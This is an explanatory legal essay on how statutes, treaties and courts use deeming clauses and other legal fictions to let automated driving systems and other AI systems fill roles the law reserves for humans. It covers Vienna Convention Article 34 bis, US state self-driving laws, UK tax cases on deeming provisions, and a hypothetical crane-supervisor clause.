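# When the Law Treats an AI System as Filling a Human Role

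## Roles that the law requires a human to fill

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 is a treaty that keeps countries' traffic rules broadly alike so that people and vehicles can cross borders. It has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' entry for the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which in 1968 was understood to mean a human being. Since July 2022 the treaty has contained Article 34 bis, whose text the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office laid before Parliament as *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). Under that article, the requirement is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system", provided the system complies with the applicable technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. An automated driving system is hardware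 and software that together perform the whole task of driving for a sustained period.

The amendment did not change the definition of a driver. In the treaty text that the Dutch government publishes on Overheid.nl, a driver is still "any person who drives" a vehicle. On the plainest reading, then, a self-driving car satisfies the requirement to have a driver even though it has none.

Article 8 is an example of a role requirement, which is a legal rule that a human, or a certain kind of human, must do an act or hold a post. Many other rules do the same, such as those that require a doctor to prescribe, a company officer to sign accounts, or an official to decide applications. Once an AI system can do the work, a legislature, regulator or court may want to treat the requirement as met without the human. It often does so through a legal fiction, a statement that lawmakers treat as true while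 knowing that it is or may be false.

### What the requirement bundles together

A rule that asks for a human gets several things at once, and the driver of a car shows most of them clearly.

The driver performs the driving task, which the amended Convention calls "dynamic control" and which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to traffic and signalling. The driver also needs a licence, which someone must earn and the state can take away. Driving requires judgement too, because traffic codes cannot list every situation. They therefore include standards, such as driving at a speed that suits the conditions, that the driver must apply.

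The law also relies on the driver's physical presence, which is easier to overlook. US vehicle safety regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits directly behind the steering controls, and many equipment rules are written for a person with hands and feet in that seat. After a crash, someone has to stop, call for help and give a name. Police can question that person, and a court can fine, ban or imprison them. A driver can also refuse an employer's order to take a lorry with failing brakes onto the road, and has a reason to, because part of the penalty would fall on the driver personally.

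Lawmakers rarely had to separate these elements, because any human in the role had all of them. In a 2016 letter to Google's self-driving car project, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, acknowledged that its standards dated from a time when it was reasonable to assume a steering wheel, pedals and a human driver. Utah has since separated some of the elements. The chapter of the Utah Code titled *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has separate sections on operating the vehicle; licensing and responsibility for compliance; duties after a crash; and registration, title and insurance.

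A driving system can perform the driving task, and technical approval can stand in for the licence and arguably for some of the judgement. Other parts of the driver's role are harder to replace, because the threat of losing a licence or going to prison does not deter software, and whether it refuses a dangerous instruction depends on what its makers built. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* described the treaty change as letting each country ensure "that the duties normally placed on a driver are still fulfilled". Article 34 bis leaves domestic law to specify those duties and who must perform them.

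The elements have different relative importance in other roles. The law requires a witness to a signature almost entirely so that someone is present, whereas it requires an officer to certify a company's accounts mainly so that someone can be punished if the figures are false. A machine may therefore be an excellent substitute in one role and a poor one in another, even if it does both tasks equally well.

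### Five ways to do without the human

A regulator or court can decide that existing language already covers a machine. NHTSA did this with the word "driver" in its letter to Google. No occupant of Google's proposed car could steer it, so the agency reasoned that no occupant could be the driver and instead identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

An agency can interpret an existing rule without new legislation, but interpretation has narrow limits. NHTSA wrote that an interpretation may clarify a rule but not change its substance. One brake standard required that the driver work the brakes "by means of a foot control". NHTSA accepted that the driving system was the driver, but concluded that the car would still fail the standard as written because the system had no feet or hands. For some other rules, such as one requiring controls to be operable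 by the driver, the agency accepted Google's reading but had no test for whether a computer complied.

A **deeming clause**, such as Article 34 bis, requires something to be treated as true for legal purposes, whether or not it is. Its drafters don't have to claim that a word covered the machine all along, as a regulator interpreting the word does, and they can attach any conditions they like. Article 34 bis applies only while the system is in use, and only in the territory of the country whose rules the system meets.

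A deeming clause also differs from a presumption, which is a conclusion that courts draw until someone proves otherwise. Proof that nobody was driving would defeat a presumption that the car had a driver, but Article 34 bis would still apply, because it is meant for cars that nobody is driving.

**An attribution rule** counts the act or knowledge of one person or machine as that of another person. The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model law for US states, treats a company, the "automated driving provider", as the driver while the car is driving itself. TPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) notes that if the car crosses into a state without similar provisions, the provider stops being the driver and that state's ordinary definition of a driver applies, even though the car and the journey are the same. Of the five routes, only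 this one by its nature puts a person back in the human's place. Here that person is a company, which can at least pay a fine.

A **waiver** leaves the requirement in force, but an authority excuses someone from complying, usually for a limited time and on conditions. US law allows exemptions for manufacturers who can show that their design is as safe as the standard requires. NHTSA suggested this option to Google for the foot brake as an interim step while the agency considered changing the rules.

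**Repeal of the requirement.** The legislature can drop the rule for everyone or for a class of cases. Another section of the Utah Code (2019) exempts on-demand networks of cars whose systems need no human standing by to take over. Any provision covered by that section that "reasonably applies only to a human driver" does not apply to them. The legislature therefore doesn't have to find each such provision itself, but someone else must decide, rule by rule, which ones are only about humans.

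Legislatures mix these methods freely. The section of the Utah Code headed *Licensing* (2019) keeps the task by making an engaged driving system "the operator" of the vehicle. This is a deeming clause in substance, although the word "deem" does not appear. The section translates a conventional driver's physical acts by requiring the system to perform them all electronically, and it drops the qualification by providing that the system needs no licence.

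The choice of method matters most when something goes wrong and a court has to decide who was driving. The driver is the machine under NHTSA's reading and a company under the uniform act. A waiver or a repeal may leave no legal driver unless the legislature designates one elsewhere.

### Filling a role without becoming a person

A legal person is, roughly, anything that can have rights and duties of its own. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are the most familiar artificial ones. A machine that the law calls an operator might seem closer to becoming a legal person.

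Utah's legislators evidently see no conflict between treating a driving system as a vehicle's operator and denying artificial intelligence legal personhood. Five years after making driving systems operators, the Utah Legislature enacted *H.B. 249* (2024), which bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the history of that law and of a similar Idaho statute from 2022. Utah amended its rules on automated vehicles in 2026, and according to PolicyRisk's summary of *S.B. 292* (2026), an engaged system still counts as the operator and needs no licence.

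Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, which goes back to the jurist John Chipman Gray in 1909, a person is anything that has either legal rights or legal duties. Under Utah law, an automated driving system "is responsible for the compliant operation of the vehicle". A delivery robot has "the rights and obligations applicable to a pedestrian", according to the text of a separate Utah statute on FindLaw. Taken literally and combined with Gray's definition, these provisions would make both machines legal persons.

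The pedestrian clause is better read as shorthand for applying traffic rules to the robot than taken literally. It determines who yields to whom at a crossing, but it does not let the robot sue a motorist who cuts it off.

The theorist Visa Kurki's account of personhood fits these cases better. As Liebman explains it, personhood is a bundle of "incidents". Active incidents include the ability to make contracts, bring lawsuits or bear liability, while passive ones include owning property, protection of one's life and liberty, and not being property oneself. No single incident is enough to make something a person. An AI system deemed to be a driver has at most a small part of one incident, and its owner can still sell it or switch it off.

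Kurki's account also covers an uglier precedent, American slavery law, which held enslaved people criminally responsible while treating them as property. In 1859 Chief Justice Taney ruled that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a statute on mail theft, but this gave her none of the protections of personhood. If a statute could call her a "person" without giving her those protections, it can certainly call an AI system an "operator" without giving it them.

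Courts have also long given objects a formal part in proceedings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, in which the casks were nominally the defendant. This let the court settle who was entitled to the wine even if the owner was absent or unknown, and nobody supposed that the casks had rights. The paper finds that wherever the law has ruled on the question, it treats AI systems as objects and traces responsibility for what they do back to people or companies. The paper considers this approach adequate for the systems of 2025 but says it could become untenable for some future ones.

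*Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 paper, reports an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that existing company statutes let an algorithm direct a limited liability company through the company's operating agreement. If Bayern is right, software could have a great deal of practical legal power without a deeming clause, though the company would still be the legal person.

### Satisfying a duty without owing one

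If a driving system is not a person, it is unclear how it can comply with the law. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that because law imposes duties on persons, telling AI systems to follow it is at present a bit like telling cows or rocks to do so.

Many legal requirements are met when a certain state of affairs exists. A rule that every ship must carry lifeboats puts a duty on the shipowner, and the lifeboats satisfy it without owing any duty themselves. "Every moving vehicle shall have a driver" can work the same way, with a driving system satisfying the rule without owing a duty. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith 2020) notes that the road traffic conventions address states, drivers and vehicles, and that vehicles are subjects of neither international nor domestic law. The conventions' drafters were therefore already setting standards for things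 that could not owe duties.

A rule of conduct such as "stop at a red light" tells a driver what to do. Anyone can see whether a driverless car obeyed the rule, even though the car has no driver to receive the instruction. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise argues that what AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) do will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. Under what O'Keefe calls the "Fictive Approach", saying that an AI agent broke a law is shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

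The shorthand works well for driving, because a software-controlled car encounters the same red lights as a car driven by a human. O'Keefe doubts that it will keep working for agents that copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, since a judge would have to imagine a human doing things no human can do. O'Keefe would rather have the law impose real duties on AI agents, and leaves open whether they should also have rights. Under Gray's definition, the duties alone would make them persons, but O'Keefe avoids this result by defining personhood as a bundle of rights and duties.

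Relying on fictive duties has a more immediate problem. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, and some scholars want to extend the doctrine to people who use AI agents. As O'Keefe points out, the doctrine applies only if the employee committed a wrong. If the machine had no duty, it committed no wrong for which its user could be liable.

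When an AI system cannot owe a legal duty, a legislature can place the duty on someone who can. Utah's delivery-robot statute, as reprinted in the Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), does this. The robot must not ignore traffic signals or unreasonably obstruct pedestrians, and the company that runs it is responsible if it does, even when a technical malfunction is the cause.

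## How far courts carry a deeming clause

Utah's legislators spelled out who is responsible for a delivery robot, but many deeming clauses are a single sentence, and the judges who apply them have to decide what else to treat as true. British courts have worked out their approach mostly in tax disputes, because tax law relies heavily on legal fictions. Their guidance covers deeming clauses in general, so a British judge would probably start with it when applying a clause about an AI system.

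Lord Briggs (2020), in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs*, drew five points from earlier cases, and the other four justices of the UK Supreme Court agreed:

1. How far a fiction extends depends mainly on the wording of the statute that creates it.
2. A court should find out, if it can, what the fiction is for and between whom it operates. It should apply the fiction that far, but not where the effects would clearly fall outside those purposes.
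3. The purposes may be hard to identify, and Parliament may struggle to say exactly where the pretence should end.
4. A court should not push a fiction to unjust, absurd or anomalous results unless clear language forces it to.
5. A court should still accept whatever would inevitably follow if the fiction were true.

Briggs acknowledged that the earlier judges' remarks could "fairly be said to point in different directions". The facts of the case show how a court chooses between them.

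### An employed diver taxed as self-employed

Martin Fowler, a diver who lived in South Africa, worked on the UK's continental shelf in the tax years 2011/12 and 2012/13. The courts assumed for the appeal that he was an employee. Under a tax treaty between the two countries, the UK could tax an employee's pay for work done there, but only South Africa could tax the profits of a self-employed diver with no permanent base in the UK.

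UK law, however, treated employed divers who did certain seabed work as if they were carrying on a trade. Such divers often paid their own costs, and the clause let them claim self-employed people's more generous expense deductions. The treaty did not define "employment", and it gave undefined terms the meaning they had in the law of the country applying it. Fowler's lawyers argued that UK law therefore made him self-employed under the treaty too, so HMRC, the UK tax authority, could not tax the income. A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed.

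The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Briggs reasoned that the deeming clause had not changed the meaning of "employment". The clause used the word in its ordinary sense to identify the divers it covered, then taxed their pay as if it came from a trade. It was meant to adjust how the UK taxed these divers, and did not affect whether the UK could tax them or which country had the better claim to do so. Briggs said that reading it to exempt them from UK tax would be anomalous and contrary to that purpose.

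On the wider reading, Fowler might even have escaped tax in both countries, because South Africa would probably have regarded him as an employee and might not have taxed its residents' earnings from jobs abroad. The court gave this possibility no weight as an argument against that reading, because nobody had investigated whether South Africa taxed such earnings.

On this reasoning, a status that a statute grants for one purpose does not automatically apply under every other law that uses the same word. If a traffic act deems a driving system to be the driver, a judge would still have to decide whether it is also the driver under an insurance act or a treaty. The states that added Article 34 bis to the Vienna Convention avoided part of this problem by putting a deeming clause in the treaty itself.

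### Following a fiction to its consequences

The instruction to accept inevitable consequences goes back to *East End Dwellings Co Ltd v Finsbury Borough Council*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1952. The judges had to imagine a rebuilt block of flats and decide whether rent control would have applied to it. Lord Asquith concluded that rents for the imaginary flats would not have been limited to their 1939 level. He reasoned that anyone who has to treat an imaginary state of affairs as real must also imagine whatever would inevitably have come with it, and must not let the imagination "boggle" at those consequences.

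Fowler could have won if the court had applied only Asquith's principle, because a diver who really was carrying on a trade would also have had trading profits under the treaty.

The limit on unjust or absurd results comes from *Marshall (Inspector of Taxes) v Kerr*, a tax case about the will of a person who had died while living overseas. A deed later varied the will, and a statute treated the variation as if the dead person had made it. The family hoped the deed would secure the tax advantages of a trust set up by an overseas resident's own will. In the Court of Appeal in 1993, Peter Gibson wrote that judges should give a deeming provision its ordinary meaning, consistent with its purpose as far as they could. If that led to injustice or absurdity, they should restrict the fiction just enough to avoid it, unless the result was clearly within the fiction's purposes. The House of Lords reversed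 the outcome in 1994 but approved this approach.

Peter Gibson restated Asquith's principle in the next sentence, so he evidently thought it compatible with the absurdity limit. They mostly are compatible, because both have exceptions. Asquith's principle covers only *inevitable* consequences and doesn't apply if the law prohibits them, while the absurdity limit doesn't apply if the legislature plainly wanted the odd result. In 1981 another judge, Nourse, had said that a court should not apply a fiction that would lead to an absurd result unless that result is clearly within the fiction's purpose, but that if the result would not be absurd, the court should apply the fiction unless the result is clearly outside its purpose.

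Judges can still disagree about what is inevitable, as they did in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v DCC Holdings (UK) Limited* (2010). DCC bought government bonds from a bank and agreed to sell them back about 18 days later. In that time the bonds paid six months' interest, £28.8 million. Tax law treated the arrangement as a loan and treated DCC as having made a matching payment. One judge thought DCC should therefore pay tax on only £2.9 million, the share of the interest for those 18 days, but could deduct the full £28.8 million. In the Supreme Court, Lord Walker saw nothing in the fiction that required this mismatch and put both the taxable interest and the deduction at £2.9 million.

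Walker compared the problem to a mother in her forties telling her teenage daughter, "If you were my age you would see things differently." The remark doesn't imply that the two would no longer be mother and daughter, or that the mother must have been born a generation earlier. Similarly, nobody would argue that a clause making a machine a supervisor requires its owner to give it a lunch break. The hard cases concern consequences that are a real part of the role, such as a supervisor's duty to report an accident.

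### When the fiction contradicts the facts

Courts can limit a fiction, but in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Vermilion Holdings Ltd*, Lord Hodge (2023) rejected the idea that they can drop it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Marcus Noble was a corporate adviser. In 2006 his company received an option to buy shares in Vermilion, a software business. By early 2007 Vermilion was close to collapse, and investors would rescue it only if Noble became executive chairman and the option was reduced. Vermilion replaced the option with a smaller one, which Noble exercised in 2016, gaining £636,238.

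Income tax applied if the option was available "by reason of" employment, and capital gains tax if it was not. People can argue at length about why a company granted an option, so the statute contains a deeming clause. It treats any option an employer makes available to an employee as available by reason of the employment, unless the employer is an individual acting in the course of a family or personal relationship.

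The first tribunal found that Noble had in fact received the 2007 option because of the 2006 one, which predated the job. It refused to apply a fiction that contradicted this finding. In Scotland's Court of Session, two of the three judges sided with Noble, and one called the result of applying the clause "anomalous, absurd and unjust".

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Hodge adopted Briggs's five points and held that the tribunal had reasoned in the wrong order. Parliament had created a "bright line rule" so that nobody would need to ask why the employer granted the option. If a court asked anyway, and then used the answer to avoid applying the clause, the clause would have no effect.

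One Essex Court's *HMRC v Vermilion Holdings Ltd*, a note from the chambers of the barrister who argued HMRC's case, says more bluntly that deeming provisions often lead to results that contradict the facts, and that this is why they exist. Tax Adviser's *Vermilion Holdings* (2023) agrees with the judgment but describes a drawback. If a bank offered the same share option to all its customers, those who worked for the bank would pay income tax on their gains and the rest would not. Parliament can remove such results itself, and has done so in a similar rule about housing from employers. Council employees who rent council homes on the same terms as everyone else don't pay tax on the accommodation as a benefit of the job.

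HMRC won both cases, *Fowler* because the court limited the fiction and *Vermilion* because it refused to. The court treated the two clauses differently because they had different purposes. The clause in *Fowler* was about divers' expenses, so it did not determine which country could tax the divers, whereas the share-option clause in *Vermilion* was meant to override arguments about causation. A court therefore has no reason to limit a deeming clause merely because what it deems is false in a particular case.

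### American courts and criminal penalties

American judges give "deemed" much the same meaning. In *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019), a hunter wanted to use a hovercraft on an Alaskan river inside a national preserve, where the National Park Service banned them. A federal statute deemed only the public land within the preserve's boundaries to be part of it. The US Supreme Court concluded that the river was not public land, and so treated it as outside the preserve under the Service's ordinary rules, even though it ran within the boundaries. American courts also have a doctrine against absurd results, although judges who keep closely to a statute's text use it sparingly.

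Criminal law adds another constraint, the rule of lenity. American courts resolve serious doubt about the scope of a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and British courts follow a similar principle. In the classic example, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered stolen "motor vehicles", and the Court reasoned that ordinary people would take that phrase to mean vehicles that run on land.

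Lenity makes it hard for a prosecutor to extend a legal fiction to someone the legislature did not clearly mention. It can also help a human defendant when a deeming clause has moved the role to a machine. The defendant can argue that the machine held the role at the time, and should get the benefit of any serious doubt about whether the human still held it.

### Lon Fuller on safe and dangerous fictions

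The standard account of legal fictions comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, writing in the early 1930s. Stern (2017), in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions*, reproduces Fuller's definition, which covers both knowingly false statements and false statements that people recognise as useful, and so distinguishes fictions from lies and mistakes. According to Knauer's *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, Fuller thought that a fiction was dangerous only when someone believed it, and became less dangerous the more openly people acknowledged that it was false.

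One of Fuller's examples is the old doctrine that husband and wife are one person in law. Courts could have made this true by consistently treating the couple as one person, but they never did, and Fuller concluded that the statement misdescribed the couple's legal position. The effect of a deemed status therefore depends on which consequences the courts enforce.

The invented parties in ejectment, a lawsuit for recovering land, are an example of a legal fiction that worked well. English law originally gave this quick procedure only to tenants thrown off their land. *Chapter VIII Actions For The Recovery Of Land* explains that a landowner who wanted to use it would grant a lease to a friend, who then sued the occupier. To prove that the lease was valid, the friend had to prove the owner's title, which was the real dispute.

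In time, owners stopped granting an actual lease. They simply alleged that a fictitious tenant, John Doe, had leased the land, entered it and been evicted by the equally fictitious Richard Roe. The court let the real occupier replace Roe as defendant only if the occupier admitted the imaginary lease, entry and eviction. The Supreme Court of Georgia, relying on precedents that included *Fairclaim v. Shamtitle*, explained in 1849 that a claimant who had to prove these invented events would lose, and that the condition forced both sides to trial on the real merits.

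In 1874, Saffold explained for Alabama's Supreme Court in *Sledge v. Doe ex dem. Swift* that an occupier who refused the condition lost possession by default. According to *The Law Practice of Abraham Lincoln*, Illinois had already abolished the need for the fictitious names in 1839, and England had abolished the procedure in 1852 after about two centuries of use.

Nobody believed in John Doe, so Doe easily passes Fuller's test. The fiction was also safe because the courts pretended only about facts that didn't affect who owned the land, and decided ownership on real evidence. Doe had nothing to do after the case began, whereas a machine that the law deems a supervisor has a job to perform, and people can get hurt if it performs badly.

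Fuller compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which people can take down once they have finished building. In *Reviewing Legal Fictions* (1986), Soifer doubted that fictions are so easy to remove. Once a court accepts a small fiction, that fiction may create new relationships and expectations, as happened after American courts began to treat corporations as persons for certain constitutional purposes.

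A fiction can also do harm when it is openly false. Luft (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, gives the example of a rule deeming a child born outside marriage to be unrelated to its father. Nobody could have believed this was biologically true, but the rule could still deprive the child of whatever the law gives to relatives. Fuller's test is better at detecting fictions that mislead people than ones that openly take something away from them.

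### A clause about crane supervisors

Suppose a safety statute contains this rule: "A competent person must supervise each crane lift, sign the record of the lift, stop the lift if it becomes unsafe, and report any injury to the regulator. A competent person who fails to do so commits an offence." Building firms can't find enough supervisors, so the legislature adds a sentence: "An approved AI system is deemed to be the competent person for any lift that it supervises."

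A court could read the new clause narrowly, as only allowing the system to watch the lift, or broadly, as making the system the competent person for everything in the statute.

| Part of the rule | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise the lift | The system may do this alone | The system may do this alone |
| Sign the record | A human must sign | The system's entry counts as the signature |
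| Stop an unsafe lift | A human must be ready to stop it | Only the system has to stop it |
| Report an injury | A human must report it | Only the system has to report it |
| Offence | A human who neglects the remaining duties can commit it | Only the system can commit it |

Both readings let the system supervise, but a dispute could still arise if the approved system copes badly with high winds and, after an accident, a prosecutor argues that it was not really competent that day. *Vermilion* suggests that this argument would fail. The clause makes approval the test instead of competence, and a court that reopened the question of competence would defeat the clause. An injured worker could probably still sue the building firm for negligence, since the clause does not address what the firm owes its workers. Fuller's warning applies here too, because a site manager may easily take the word "competent"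 literally and keep lifting in weather that the system can't handle.

On signing, Asquith's principle favours the wide reading, because if the system is deemed the competent person, whatever it enters in the record is the competent person's entry. But the clause settles only who signs, and a court would still have to decide whether a line in a log is a signature. The problem with the narrow reading is that a human who never saw the lift would be vouching for it.

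**Stopping an unsafe lift.** The narrow reading undermines the clause's purpose, because a human who must be ready to stop the crane has to watch it, and the firm then needs as many supervisors as before. A court interpreting the clause by its purpose would probably treat stopping the lift as part of supervising it. But this wide reading works only if the system can control the crane. If the system can only sound an alarm, deeming it the supervisor doesn't enable it to stop the load. The foot brake was a similar obstacle for Google's car.

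The words "for any lift that it supervises" matter most for the duty to report injuries. If a falling chain hits a worker in front of the cameras, the injury happened during the lift, and the wide reading is natural. If a worker's back starts to hurt the next morning, the lift is over and the system may have no way of finding out. A court could reasonably say that the fiction ended with the lift. Both readings fit the text, so Briggs's first point, that the judge should go back to the wording, doesn't resolve the doubt.

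**Committing the offence.** If the system is the competent person for all purposes, it commits the offence when it fails to stop an unsafe lift. It isn't a legal person, so no court can try, fine or imprison it. An offence that nobody can be punished for looks like the kind of absurd result courts should avoid unless clear language requires it. A judge would therefore have good grounds for refusing to extend the fiction to the offence.

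That refusal may not help the prosecutor. When the Supreme Court confined the fiction in *Fowler*, the UK could tax Fowler as the employee he actually was. On the building site there may be no human supervisor to charge, because the firm relied on the clause and never appointed one. The prosecutor could try charging the site manager, who would reply that the statute punishes only a competent person and that nobody had given the manager that role. Strict reading of criminal statutes supports this defence.

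A British court would probably let the system supervise, sign and stop the lift, could go either way on reporting, and would not treat the system as a criminal. Convicting someone else would be much harder, because although a court can limit how far the fiction applies, it can't readily create an offence for a person the statute never mentions. Other laws might still make the firm answerable for some of the duties left with no one responsible, but the legislature could have avoided the gap by naming a person for each duty in the clause.

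## Treating an automated driving system as the driver

The crane clause is invented, but several American states have enacted similar clauses for self-driving cars. Each lets a car drive without a human driver, but differences of a few words between the statutes change who gets the ticket, who needs a licence and whom a prosecutor can charge.

### Whom the statutes make answerable

Florida's clause is the least detailed. Under the Florida Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, an engaged driving system "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle", whether or not anyone is inside. A fully autonomous car does not need a licensed human. The section does not specify who gets the ticket when the system breaks a traffic rule, so a police officer who sees an empty car run a red light has to look elsewhere in Florida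 law to find out who is responsible.

The Florida clause applies only for the purposes of the traffic chapter, and not where "the context otherwise requires". A judge could rely on that exception to hold that "operator", in a provision on penalties, must mean someone who can pay a penalty. The car's owner would reply that the legislature made the automated driving system, not the owner, the operator.

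The South Dakota Legislature closed that gap in *Automated driving system* (2024), which treats the engaged system as "the driver and operator" when assessing compliance with traffic or motor vehicle laws. The system is also deemed "licensed to operate the vehicle", a second fiction, since no one has tested it or issued it a license. The statute then attributes the vehicle's violations to its owner, "who may be charged and convicted". An owner who was asleep in the back seat, or at home, could be convicted for a mistake made by software that the owner can neither inspect nor alter.

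South Dakota's wording has a small flaw, because it makes the system the driver under "traffic or motor vehicle laws" but makes the owner responsible for breaches of "traffic and motor carrier laws". A defence lawyer could invoke the rule of lenity to argue that the owner is not responsible when the system breaches a motor vehicle law that concerns neither traffic nor motor carriers.

Texas has changed its approach. The Texas Legislature's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017) made the owner of the driving system, who might not own the car, the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The word "solely" prevented that status from applying in, say, an employment dispute. In *Fowler*, the UK Supreme Court had to set this kind of limit by interpretation.

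The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced that clause. The new law took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the state motor vehicle department's page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Under the new law, the system itself "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of assessing compliance" with those laws. Assessing compliance was the legal fiction's only purpose under the old clause and is now one example, so a Texas court has less reason to limit the fiction to traffic law. The legislature also stopped treating the system as if it held a licence and provided that no licence is necessary. Tickets go to the vehicle's owner or, if a company runs the vehicle under a state authorisation, to that company.

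The new wording leaves a gap for cars at Level 3 on the car industry's scale of automation. These cars drive themselves but need a human ready to take over. The clause that makes the system the operator covers them, but the clause on tickets covers only Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which can bring themselves to a safe stop without human help. If a Level 3 system speeds, the statute does not direct the ticket to anyone. A company could also argue that receiving a ticket is not the same as committing the offence, because Texas has no equivalent of South Dakota's "charged and convicted". A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would make the ticket pointless.

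TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*, a guide for police, identifies the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", which is not what the legislature enacted. Under the act, the software is the operator when a robotaxi carries a passenger in Texas, and a company gets any tickets. Another section of the act treats the vehicle as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) relies on companies to volunteer as "automated-driving providers." A company must declare, under penalty of perjury, that it qualifies, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities, and that sufficient evidence shows its cars can obey the rules of the road. It then designates the particular cars it will be responsible for. An owner cannot register a self-driving car that no provider has designated, so buyers have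 little reason to want one.

Once the provider has designated a car, it "is the exclusive driver of the vehicle under automated operation". It needs no driving licence, but the state can investigate it and withdraw recognition. According to the commission's commentary, the provider "should receive the speeding ticket". Automated operation continues until a human ends it, so the provider remains the driver even if the car's software fails in the middle of a junction.

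The commission also limited its legal fiction with an optional clause, under which a child alone in a self-driving car is not considered attended merely because the car is driving itself. The car legally has a driver, but that driver is a company and can't look after the child.

| Law | Legal driver or operator | Who gets the ticket | Licence | Whom a prosecutor can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
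| Florida | The system | Not specified in the section | None needed | Not specified in the section |
| South Dakota | The system | The vehicle's owner | The system counts as licensed | The vehicle's owner |
| Texas, 2017 to 2025 | The system's owner | The system's owner | The system counts as licensed | The system's owner |
| Texas, since September 2025 | The system | The vehicle's owner or the authorised company | None needed for Level 4 and 5 | Probably whoever gets the ticket; also anyone who runs a driverless commercial service without authorisation |
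| Uniform act | The provider | The provider | None needed, but the state must recognise the provider | The provider |

The uniform act seems the fairest of these, because the company responsible for the car has agreed to be and is likely to have some control over the software. South Dakota's rule is easier to enforce, because a number plate identifies the owner. Both rules make the same company responsible if it develops the software and owns and runs the fleet, but they make different parties responsible when people buy self-driving cars for themselves.

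### Article 34 bis and the older treaty text

Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention is closer to Florida's clause, because it satisfies the requirement for a driver without making anyone answerable. The system must comply with both technical rules and national law on operation. The technical rules include any applicable international ones, according to the text that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published. A permitted taxi service that installs unapproved software fails the first condition, and a car with approved equipment fails the second if it drives itself where national law forbids it. In either case, the article does not treat the car as having a driver, so the car unlawfully lacks one.

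Because of the article's territorial limit, Germany's approval of a driverless shuttle does not apply when the shuttle crosses into France. The Convention makes crossing borders much easier for human drivers, since its members generally recognise one another's driving permits. The amendment therefore lets each country allow self-driving cars on its own roads but does little for cross-border travel.

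Some lawyers doubted that the treaties had ever prohibited automated driving. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who later served as reporter for the uniform act, discussed the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic in a 2014 article, *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*. This older treaty binds the United States and also requires a driver who is able to control the vehicle. Smith thought that a human who could intervene would probably satisfy the rule, because a driver can be able to control a car without controlling it all the time.

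The members of the Vienna Convention had taken smaller steps before Article 34 bis. An amendment that took effect in 2016 treated driver-assistance systems as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they met international technical rules or if the driver could override them or switch them off. In 2018 the United Nations forum responsible for the road traffic treaties adopted a resolution, cited by the Uniform Law Commission, that advised countries on deploying "highly and fully automated vehicles". This suggests that the forum's members had not agreed that the treaties banned such vehicles.

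The flexible reading is convincing for a car that a person can take over, perhaps even from a distance. It is strained for a car that nobody can steer, because the only possible "driver" is the software, and the treaty's drafters wrote about drivers who control vehicles or guide animals. Article 34 bis resolves the question for Vienna Convention countries that meet its conditions. The United States never joined that convention, so it must still rely on the flexible reading of the 1949 text.

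### Standards written for hands and feet

In its 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA found that it could not resolve every conflict with the federal safety standards through interpretation. One obstacle was the requirement for a foot-operated brake. Another was the lighting standard, which called for a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel turns back. A car with no steering wheel can't have such a signal, even if the automated driving system counts as its driver.

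Google could have complied by fitting a steering wheel and pedals, but it objected that passengers might use them to override the system and make the car less safe. Rewriting the standards was the more durable solution. In 2022, NHTSA rewrote some of its crash-protection rules to remove the assumption that every car has a driver's seat with a steering wheel in front of it.

Congress has concentrated on the design of the vehicles too. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for how vehicles perform, while the states register them, license drivers and enforce the rules of the road. The Uniform Law Commission noted that two bills in the 2017–18 Congress would have "ambiguously expanded" federal power to displace state law, but neither became law. An early version of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would have made developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument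 from evidence that their system is safe. It would also have let a manufacturer exempt 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500, but neither measure would have determined who gets a speeding ticket.

### After a crash

A driver who injures someone must usually stop, stay at the scene, give a name and insurance details, and help the injured person. In Texas, these duties come from Chapter 550 of the Transportation Code. S.B. No. 2807 requires the automated vehicle, a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver to comply with that chapter, which, read literally, puts a legal duty on the vehicle itself.

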